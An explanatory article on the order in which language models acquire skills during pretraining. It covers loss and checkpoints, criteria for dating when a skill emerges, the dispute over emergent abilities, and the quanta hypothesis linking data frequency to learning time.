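# The order in which language models learn skills during training

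## How language models are trained and how their progress is recorded

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Before training, it produces strings of random word fragments. After weeks of training on trillions of words, it can write grammatically, recall facts, translate, do arithmetic and write working code. It learns these skills at different times. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* and found that the models learned to copy a word first and to do multi-step arithmetic much later. A skill here is anything that a fixed set of test items can measure, and a model's learning order is the ranking of its skills by when each first appears during training. Researchers find this order by testing copies of the model that its developers saved along the way, so the evidence depends on how training works and on which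 developers have published their saved copies.

### Predicting the next token

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

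$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly where training starts. "Loss" by itself usually means the average loss per token over a large body of text. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss.

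The model's predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, of which even a small model has tens of millions. Training adjusts them in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, measures the loss on it, and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version of the rule,

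$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where *L* is the loss on the batch and *η* is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of the move. Pythia, a series of models from the research group EleutherAI, gives a sense of the quantities. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, used batches of 2,097,152 tokens and took 143,000 steps, for a total of just under 300 billion tokens.

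Engineers vary the learning rate over a run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models with a learning rate that rose from zero to a peak over the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve designed to reach a tenth of the peak. A late step therefore tends to change the weights less than an early one, so the amount of learning in a thousand steps varies over a run.

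Engineers also shuffle the documents before training, so a batch from the first day and a batch from the fortieth are random draws from the same data mixture, with the same proportions of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. If a model trained on shuffled data learns to copy text before it learns to add, the reason cannot be that sums appeared later in the data.

Training still depends partly on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes both, and changing it produces a different run with the same training setup. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Those 45 runs are the main public resource for distinguishing patterns that recur across runs from those that appeared only once.

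How low the loss ends up is fairly predictable. Scaling laws describe it with power laws in the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*, typically in the form

$$L(N, D) \approx L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

so that each doubling of *N* or *D* shrinks its own term by a constant factor, down to a floor *L*∞ that no amount of either removes. The formula forecasts average error and contains no information about which skills the model will have at that error.

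### The phases of training

Developers now train language models in phases. The first and longest is pretraining, which took 90 to 95 percent of the computation for OLMo 2. Over 95 percent of the pretraining tokens came from web pages. Mid-training follows, using selected data. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues raised the share of high-quality web pages and reference works, added synthetic mathematics problems, and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, a decrease usually called annealing. The model still learns to predict the next token during mid-training, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this unchanged objective as one feature that distinguishes mid-training from what comes after it.

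Post-training comes next and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe this process for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, in *Olmo 3* (2025). The model trains on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and the training program reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Before post-training, the model goes through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and a short extra stage for long documents. Pretraining also takes far more steps than the other two stages. The checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) run to step 1,413,814 for Olmo 3's pretraining, about 47,600 for mid-training and 11,921 for long documents.

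Most research on learning order concerns pretraining, partly because of its length. Another reason is that while the data mixture stays constant, the order in which skills appear reflects the model and the data as a whole. After engineers switch to a mixture rich in mathematics, a jump in mathematical skill partly reflects when they chose to switch.

### Checkpoints and the open model series

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a known point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that a hardware fault doesn't force them to start again. Researchers can also give every checkpoint the same test and plot the scores. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) did this with 360 checkpoints of their model Amber on four standard benchmarks. Even on these coarse measures, abilities developed at different times. Scores for school science questions and for choosing sensible endings to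 passages rose throughout. The score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell at first and then rose, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, seemed to decline.

Few outsiders can produce such records themselves. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that work on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Research on learning order therefore relies on a few model series whose developers published the checkpoints and data.

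| Series | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per run |
| Amber (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| Crystal, first released as CrystalCoder (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143 |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1 to 32 billion | about 4 to 6 trillion | thousands across the series |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion | all intermediate checkpoints |

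Pythia is the smallest and oldest of these and still the best controlled. All its sizes were trained on the same text, an English collection called The Pile, in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large Pythia model cannot come from the data. Biderman and colleagues saved the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. The early checkpoints capture the start of learning, which evenly spaced ones would miss. Amber and Crystal, from the LLM360 project, allow a different comparison because they are the same size but Crystal's data contain far more code. The Olmo series is closest to current practice. Since the first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), its developers have supplied tools that show which documents the model was trained on at each step. Newer projects continue to release checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026),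 for example, describes a release with checkpoints from every major stage.

The spacing of checkpoints limits what a study can claim, because two skills that first appear between the same two checkpoints can't be ordered. An appendix to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses OLMo 2 to order three abilities: copying a label that recurs in the prompt, holding back when no label recurs, and retrieving the label that fits an item's class. In the 1-billion-parameter model, copying was present at the first checkpoint tested, holding back appeared between 315 and 839 billion tokens, and retrieval never appeared. In the 7-billion-parameter model, retrieval appeared by 630 billion tokens, but the other two abilities were already present at the first checkpoint, at 42 billion tokens, so neither model alone shows the full sequence. The experiment also included a Pythia model, but it scored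 at chance throughout and provided no evidence about the order. Wide gaps between checkpoints are common. Liu, Sun and colleagues, for example, sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens.

### The distance to the closed models of 2026

None of these series includes a frontier model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10²² operations for the largest Pythia model and 10²⁴ for the larger Olmo 3. Outsiders mostly have to guess the figures for closed models. In a rare disclosure, covered by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations per training run, and many used far less. If so, most of them used at most about a hundred times as many operations as the larger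 Olmo 3, and possibly much less.

OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining losses in November and December 2026, but each point on those curves is a different model, so the curves don't show the order in which any one model acquired its skills. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and a pretraining record doesn't include the skills a closed model gains there.

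Even when developers release a model's weights, they usually publish little about how they trained it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 27 such releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The average score was about five, and none of the releases gave access to its training code. Statements about learning order in the strongest models of 2026 are therefore extrapolated from smaller models trained on other data.

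### Smooth loss, sudden skills

In a typical training run, the loss drops steeply at first and then declines slowly and evenly for weeks, but individual abilities often follow a different pattern. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, gave checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model a deliberately trivial quiz. The prompt stated that corn is yellow, asked what color corn is, and listed four colors marked A to D, so the model only had to match the stated answer to its letter. Between steps 80,000 and 100,000, accuracy rose from near 25 percent, the rate for random guessing, to near 100 percent. Some of those checkpoints still did badly on harder quizzes in the same format, which suggests that the model learned to answer by letter separately from learning the knowledge that such quizzes are supposed to measure.

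The loss curve can stay smooth even when a model gains an ability suddenly, mostly because it averages over so many tokens. Suppose a new ability affects one token in ten thousand and cuts the loss on those tokens by 3. The overall loss then falls by 0.0003, too little to notice on the curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) explain in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that many S-shaped drops at different times add up to a smooth line. They then tried to recover the separate drops. In a model trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by the shape of their loss curves picked out the positions of the digits. Splitting the loss further, by the direction in which the weights were moving, also picked out carrying.

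Abilities can also disappear and return. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B a few solved sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by an unsolved sum whose answer was not 4. The model got 81 percent of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common datasets stayed stable. The test was designed to induce the model to continue the pattern, so swings this large are probably not typical. Still, a single checkpoint is weak evidence that a model has or lacks a skill, and when a skill counts as learned depends on the criterion a researcher chooses.

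The order in which models gain skills matters to people who test them for dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build biological or nuclear weapons. Testers cannot tell from a smooth loss curve when a model gains such a capability, but they can watch a precursor task, an easier test that they expect the model to pass first. This gives warning only if the model does learn the easier skill first, and early enough for someone to act.

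## What it means for a skill to have been learned by a certain point

A model's accuracy on a skill usually rises over many checkpoints, often unevenly, so researchers have to choose a criterion for when the skill counts as learned. The emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the model meets that criterion. Switching from one reasonable criterion to another can reverse the order in which two skills emerge.

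### Criteria of emergence

An absolute threshold is a fixed accuracy *θ* that applies to every skill and every model. If *a(t)* is the model's accuracy at checkpoint *t*, the emergence time is

$$T_{\text{abs}} = \min\{t : a(t) \ge \theta\}$$

Liu and colleagues tried thresholds of 50 and 80 percent. They also tried relative thresholds, which put the bar at a fraction *α* of the best accuracy that the same model ever reaches on the same skill:

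$$T_{\text{rel}} = \min\{t : a(t) \ge \alpha \cdot \max_{u} a(u)\}$$

Nobody knows that maximum until training ends, so a relative threshold can't date a skill while a run is in progress.

The two definitions can disagree, as in this invented example of two skills in one model:

| Invented skill | Best accuracy | Reaches half of its best | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 27.5% at 100 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
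| B | 95% | 47.5% at 190 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |

With an absolute threshold of 50 percent, reached when the model becomes right half the time, the model learns B at 200 billion tokens and A at 400 billion. The order reverses with a relative threshold of half the maximum, reached when the model has made half the progress it will ever make. It then learns A at 100 billion tokens and B at 190 billion.

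An absolute threshold is better suited than a relative one to finding out what a model can do. Liu and colleagues prefer it because a weak model can reach half of its own low maximum without any useful competence, and they found that models agree much less on the order of skills under relative thresholds. But a skill that levels off just below an absolute threshold never counts as learned. Liu and colleagues put all such skills in one group at the end of the order, which discards any order among them.

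A stricter variant counts a skill as learned only if accuracy stays above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. This protects against lucky guesses on short tests. Three of the logic tasks that Liu and colleagues used have only 12 true-or-false items each. A model that guesses at random gets at least 10 of the 12 right about 2 percent of the time, enough to pass an 80 percent threshold. If it guessed afresh at each of 20 checkpoints, it would have a 32 percent chance of passing at least once, but only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three times in a row. Neighboring checkpoints tend to make similar guesses, so the real protection is weaker. The rule also gives a later date for any skill whose accuracy swings up and down.

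A fourth criterion uses a single test item. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave Pythia models the beginning of a text with one right continuation, such as a string of numbers repeated up to its last token. They counted the skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the right token *y\** became the model's most probable next token:

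$$\arg\max_{y}\; p_t(y \mid x) = y^*$$

The researchers used binary search to avoid testing all 154 checkpoints. This works only if a model that gets an item right never gets it wrong later, and they checked that this was true of their items. That condition would not have held for the sums that Olmo 3 solved, stopped solving and solved again within 40 billion tokens.

The single-item criterion is exact, but it measures when the model learned the skill for only one string of text. When Baherwani and colleagues tested several items from the same task, the model learned them at different times. Average accuracy can therefore rise gradually even if the model learns each item suddenly.

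### Exact matching and the dispute over emergent abilities

Scoring can also distort in the opposite direction and make gradual learning look sudden. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if every token is right. Suppose the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its accuracy on answers of *L* tokens is then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its accuracy on five-token answers is 3 percent when *p* is 0.5, 17 percent when *p* is 0.7 and 59 percent when *p* is 0.9. Accuracy reaches a threshold of 50 percent when *p* is 0.5 for one-token answers, but only when *p* is 0.87 for five-token answers. If the model improved at the same rate on both, the skill with short answers would still seem to emerge first. Liu and colleagues score all 91 of their tasks by exact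 match, and the answers range from a single letter to a French word spelled backwards in capitals, so some of the delay in the harder tasks may come from the length of their answers.

Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether scoring methods make gradual improvement look sudden, mostly by comparing models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if large models have it and small models don't, so that extrapolating from the small models wouldn't predict it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues suspected that exact matching, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, contributed to such jumps.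 On six tasks, the loss on the right answer was improving in small models even while their scores were near chance. But they considered exact matching an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model picks from a few options and partial credit isn't an issue.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the choice of metric, and they used the formula above to show how. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need changing to correct the answer, the improvement with size became smooth. When they generated more test problems, all the models scored above chance even under exact matching, so the earlier zeros were partly due to small tests.

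Schaeffer and colleagues also reported that over 92 percent of the abilities others had marked as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When they replaced it with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps on classification tasks disappeared for Google's LaMDA models.

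The argument had weak points. To find jumps across BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula that divides the total gain by a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a series of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall below their cutoff for a jump, although the last step is plainly one. Edit distance is also a questionable measure of arithmetic, because a four-digit sum with only the first digit wrong counts as almost correct but may be off by thousands.

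Stronger counterevidence came from studies that used continuous scores and still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and compared accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve markedly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In Baherwani and colleagues' runs, the probability of the right token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with a continuous equivalent, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The scores of addition models trained from different seeds still fell into two separate groups.

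As of late 2026, the choice of metric is thought to explain some reported jumps but not others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and add that researchers can't yet say which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. Continuous scores have proved useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a set of experiments on 25 collections of training text, in which scores based on probabilities made results on five common benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable using 0.01 percent of the target computation.

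An emergence time based on exact match shows when the model could get a whole answer right, which is often what matters to a user, but it's a poor guide to when learning began.

### Prompts, guessing and gaps between checkpoints

A model can also fail a test because of how the prompt presents the task. For example, before the Olmo model learned to match answers to letters, it would have done badly on any quiz with lettered answers, even one about facts it could recall in other formats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them before claiming that an ability has emerged.

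Better results under a new prompt may be noise. Wei and colleagues give an example from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when the prompt included one worked example. With several examples, it scored about 55 percent on the development questions, but this improvement disappeared on the official test set. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might explain the failure. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general type, later scored well above chance.

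Random guessing sets a different floor for each kind of test: 25 percent with four options, 50 percent for true-or-false questions and nearly zero when the model must write the answer itself. Liu and colleagues describe their absolute thresholds as above chance for every task, which is true of 80 percent but not of 50. A common correction rescales accuracy *a* by the chance level *c*:

$$a' = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

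If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, 80 percent accuracy becomes 0.80 for written answers, 0.73 for four-option questions and 0.60 for true-or-false questions. The same raw accuracy threshold is therefore easiest to pass on true-or-false tests. Thresholds set relative to a model's best score have a worse problem. Suppose a model's answer to a four-option question is the option it assigns the highest probability, and its accuracy never exceeds 40 percent. Half of that maximum is 20 percent, but an untrained model would score about 25 percent by guessing, so the skill would count as learned before training started.

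The reliability of an emergence time also depends on the number of test items. The tasks in Liu and colleagues' collection have between 5 and 1,000 items. If a model's true accuracy is 50 percent, its measured score is typically off by about 11 percentage points on a 20-item test and by less than 2 points on a 971-item test. On the short tests, chance alone can easily shift an emergence time by a checkpoint or more.

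A skill emerges at some point between the last checkpoint that fails the test and the first that passes, and Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so the midpoint is off by about a billion tokens at most. Twenty checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens are about 50 billion apart. With checkpoints at 100, 150 and 200 billion tokens, the invented skill B would be dated to 200 billion under both thresholds. Skill A would still come first under the relative threshold and last under the absolute one, so the two thresholds would give different orders even with finer spacing.

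### Learning that precedes better performance

A model may also build part of a skill before any score improves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used many different amounts of computation to train small models on ten problems with known step-by-step solutions, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. In six of the ten tasks, the loss barely moved or fell slowly over a wide range of computation, then dropped quickly. Individual training runs had similar plateaus and drops. Loss is a continuous measure, so a pass mark can't explain the pattern.

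Naidu and colleagues then looked inside the models for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition. They used linear probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict a value from the network's internal activity. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples, tested it on 1,000 others, and compared it with a probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The probes could read several intermediate results while the loss was still on its plateau, and Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. Some appeared at the same time, even though the textbook algorithm must compute one before the other.

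To test whether the models used these features, the researchers erased the probe's direction from the network. For comparison, they erased a random direction instead.

| Task | Erased feature | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 16-bit numbers | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Adding 16-bit numbers | Next digit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
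| Adding 32-bit numbers | Next digit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exploring a network of 11 points | List of points still to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Most of the features mattered, though the next digit made no difference for 16-bit numbers. Losses were tiny before erasure, so the models had already mastered the task. The experiment therefore shows that finished models depend on the features, but not what the features did during the plateau. Many quiet features also became harder to read again in the models with the most training, perhaps because those models had switched to another method.

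Carrying was also the skill that Kangaslahti and colleagues recovered by splitting up the loss. Their addition model had 9 million parameters, and they measured it every 20 steps on 1,250 problems. If the weights move by Δ*θ* between two measurements, the change in loss on an example *x* is approximately a sum over directions *b*:

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_{b} \langle b, \nabla L(x) \rangle \, \langle b, \Delta\theta \rangle$$

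Each term is the part of the change in loss that comes from the parameters moving along one direction. The full method also corrects for the curvature of the loss. When answer digits were grouped by when their losses changed along the same direction, 97 percent of the digits in the purest group involved a carry. The highest share in any group was 51 percent when digits were grouped by their ordinary loss curves.

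They also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out. Of the groups found by direction, 35.5 percent had their sharpest turn in that flat period, compared with none of the groups found from ordinary loss curves. These figures probably overstate the method's advantage somewhat, because splitting by direction produces many more groups from which to pick the purest, and every curve has a sharpest turn, even if it is a small one. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammar, including a group of cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The method needs very frequent checkpoints, which larger models seldom have.

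Both experiments concern mechanisms, the computations inside a model that a skill depends on. A model can have such a mechanism and still give wrong answers because other parts are missing or the prompt doesn't trigger it. It may then answer correctly under one prompt, which meets the single-item criterion, long before it answers reliably. To count as reliable, it must score high on many items and several phrasings, from one checkpoint to the next. "The model learned addition at 200 billion tokens" could mean that the mechanism had formed, that the model answered correctly under one prompt, or that it answered reliably, and these may happen at very different points in training.

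The date when a skill's mechanism forms appeals to people who monitor for dangerous capabilities because it is the earliest of the possible dates. Barez and colleagues list similar cases in language models, including one in which the internal structure for tracking syntax formed before scores on a grammar test rose. They also warn that nearly all this evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the completed mechanism in a trained model, work out what to measure, and then measure it in earlier checkpoints. Someone monitoring a new model during training has no completed mechanism to study.

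## Frequency in the data as the cause of learning order

To forecast when a skill will appear, researchers need a cause they can measure before training starts. The most developed candidate is frequency in the training data. Because engineers shuffle the data, a common skill comes up in nearly every batch and a rare one only occasionally. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a mathematical theory. The theory was meant to explain why average loss falls along a smooth power law while some abilities appear suddenly, but it also implies an order of learning.

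### The quanta hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues conjecture that the task of predicting text breaks down into indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill. They call these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. One quantum might retrieve a fact, and another might carry out an algorithm. The hypothesis has three premises:

1. Quanta are discrete. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has.
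2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. This puts them in a natural order, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model, or one with more training, gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies at which predictions draw on the quanta follow a power law, with a few very common quanta and a long tail of rare ones.

A skill that researchers can measure with test items may draw on one quantum or on hundreds.

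### From use frequency to loss and learning time

Number the quanta from the most to the least frequent, and let *p*ₖ be the share of predictions that benefit from quantum *k*. The power law is then

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where *α* sets how fast the frequencies fall, and the constant *ζ*(*α* + 1) makes the shares add up to 1.

Michaud and colleagues then simplify in two ways. They assume that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and that learning a quantum always cuts the loss on its predictions from the same value *b* to the same value *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta has a loss of *a* on the predictions they cover and *b* on the rest:

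$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

Replacing the last sum with an integral gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\; n^{-\alpha}$$

With *α* = 0.4, about 32 percent of predictions still depend on a quantum the model hasn't learned when it has learned 10 quanta, 13 percent when it has learned 100, and 5 percent when it has learned 1,000. The model learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many that the average loss falls smoothly.

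Linking this to model size requires one more assumption, that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *C*. A model with *N* parameters then has room for about *N/C* quanta, and the excess loss (the part above *a*) is proportional to *N* raised to the power −*α*.

Data set a different limit. Suppose a model needs *τ* relevant examples to learn a quantum. A training set of *D* examples contains about *D·p*ₖ examples for quantum *k*, so the last quantum the model can learn is the one for which this number equals *τ*:

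$$D\,p_n = \tau \;\Rightarrow\; n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \;\Rightarrow\; L - a \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

The data exponent is therefore smaller than the parameter exponent. With *α* = 0.4, halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times as many parameters but 11 times as much data.

That derivation suits a model that goes through a limited training set many times. When a model sees each text only once, the limit is how fast it learns. The gradient for a batch is an average over the batch's examples, and only the examples that need a quantum push the weights toward it. If those examples are half as common, the push is half as strong and learning should take twice as many steps. Learning time is then proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. If the first quantum takes *T* steps, quantum *k* takes

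$$T_k = T\,\frac{p_1}{p_k} = T\,k^{\alpha+1}$$

With *α* = 0.4, the 10th quantum takes about 25 times as long to learn as the first, and the 100th about 630 times as long. The exponent for training steps is the same as the one for data.

Suppose a model needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a skill, and the skill helps with one sample in a million. The model then needs a billion samples to learn it. If the developers make the relevant text ten times as common in the data mixture, the model needs only 100 million. By the same arithmetic, a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia was, could learn any such skill that helps with at least one token in 300 million.

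### A toy problem with known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem whose quanta and frequencies they chose. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, and its position identifies one of 500 subtasks. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among those 100, and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones there is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which of the 161,700 possible sets each subtask uses. The researchers set *α* to 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

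One experiment used small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, trained on subtasks that appeared at different frequencies in the data. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the average loss across subtasks declined smoothly. Networks solved more of the subtasks when they were larger or had more training data.

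The problem suits the hypothesis unusually well because partial progress barely improves a network's predictions. A network that has found two of the three positions predicts no better than one that has found none, because the third bit is random. Partial knowledge is usually more helpful in language, where a model with a rough grasp of grammar predicts the next word better than a model with none.

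Even here, the learning-time rule was inaccurate. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned when its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that learning time scaled as the subtask's frequency *p* to the power −0.81 instead of the predicted −1. At that rate, the 10th most common subtask takes 14 times as long to learn as the most common one, instead of the predicted 25, and the 100th takes 185 times as long, instead of 630. The average loss also fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

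The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is a likely reason why learning time can grow more slowly than 1/*p*, where *p* is a skill's frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind the quanta hypothesis, points out that learning time is proportional to 1/*p* only under plain gradient descent, which changes weights in proportion to the gradient. Developers normally train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and so partly compensates for a weak signal. In a simplified simulation with two skills, the rarer skill's learning time grew as 1/*p* under plain gradient descent and more slowly under Adam. Under an optimizer that used only the sign of each gradient, the rarer skill took at most about twice as long as the common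 one. In a small network trained with Adam on two parity tasks, a tenfold difference in frequency only about doubled the learning time.

On the problem with 500 subtasks, the best settings of Adam tended to give exponents between the predictions of the quanta model and the Domino model. In the Domino model, a network learns skills strictly one after another. Both models predict that a network learns the more frequent skill first. Frequency may therefore predict the order of skills better than the time between them.

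Frequency doesn't predict the learning order exactly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks that were equally complex but differed in frequency. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that a more frequent task was always learned before a less frequent one.

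### Losses on single tokens

Nobody has a list of the subtasks that make up language, so Michaud and colleagues looked at individual tokens. They gave Pythia models of different sizes about 10 million tokens of text that the models had not seen in training, and recorded the loss on each token. If a token depends on a single quantum, its loss should drop at one model size and barely change at the others. They call such tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene.

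Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This is consistent with the quantization hypothesis if most tokens are polygenic, meaning that many quanta (discrete skills) each improve the prediction a little. But the hypothesis is then hard to refute, because a sudden drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline counts as many, even if the model simply learned the token gradually. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption, and accept that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation.

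The sudden drops aren't firm evidence either. The researchers trained one model of each size, and they note that a drop could be noise that averaging over several seeds would remove. They also compared finished models of different sizes, so their curves are evidence about learning order only if a small model late in training resembles a large one early in training, which the hypothesis assumes.

The distribution of token losses also differed from the toy problem, where a network had either solved a subtask or not. In Pythia, losses near zero were the most common, but the rest didn't form a second cluster. Tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most to the average loss.

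Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether models learn skills in discrete units. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed their method of splitting the loss by direction partly to deal with polygenic tokens, and its success with carrying in arithmetic suggests that at least some gradual loss curves contain sudden ones. But Naidu and colleagues found quiet features before sudden drops in loss, which suggests that such a drop can be the last stage of a longer process, so a sudden drop doesn't establish that the model acquired one indivisible unit.

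### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta of a real language model. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, the weight changes that would improve one should resemble those that would improve the other. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly, leaving out those it could get right by copying an earlier phrase. They then computed the gradient for each token and clustered the tokens by the angles between every pair of gradients.

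Many of the groups made sense to a human reader. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence by adding one, so the predicted tokens were different numbers. In most groups, the predicted token was always the same, usually for a common reason. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one group consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

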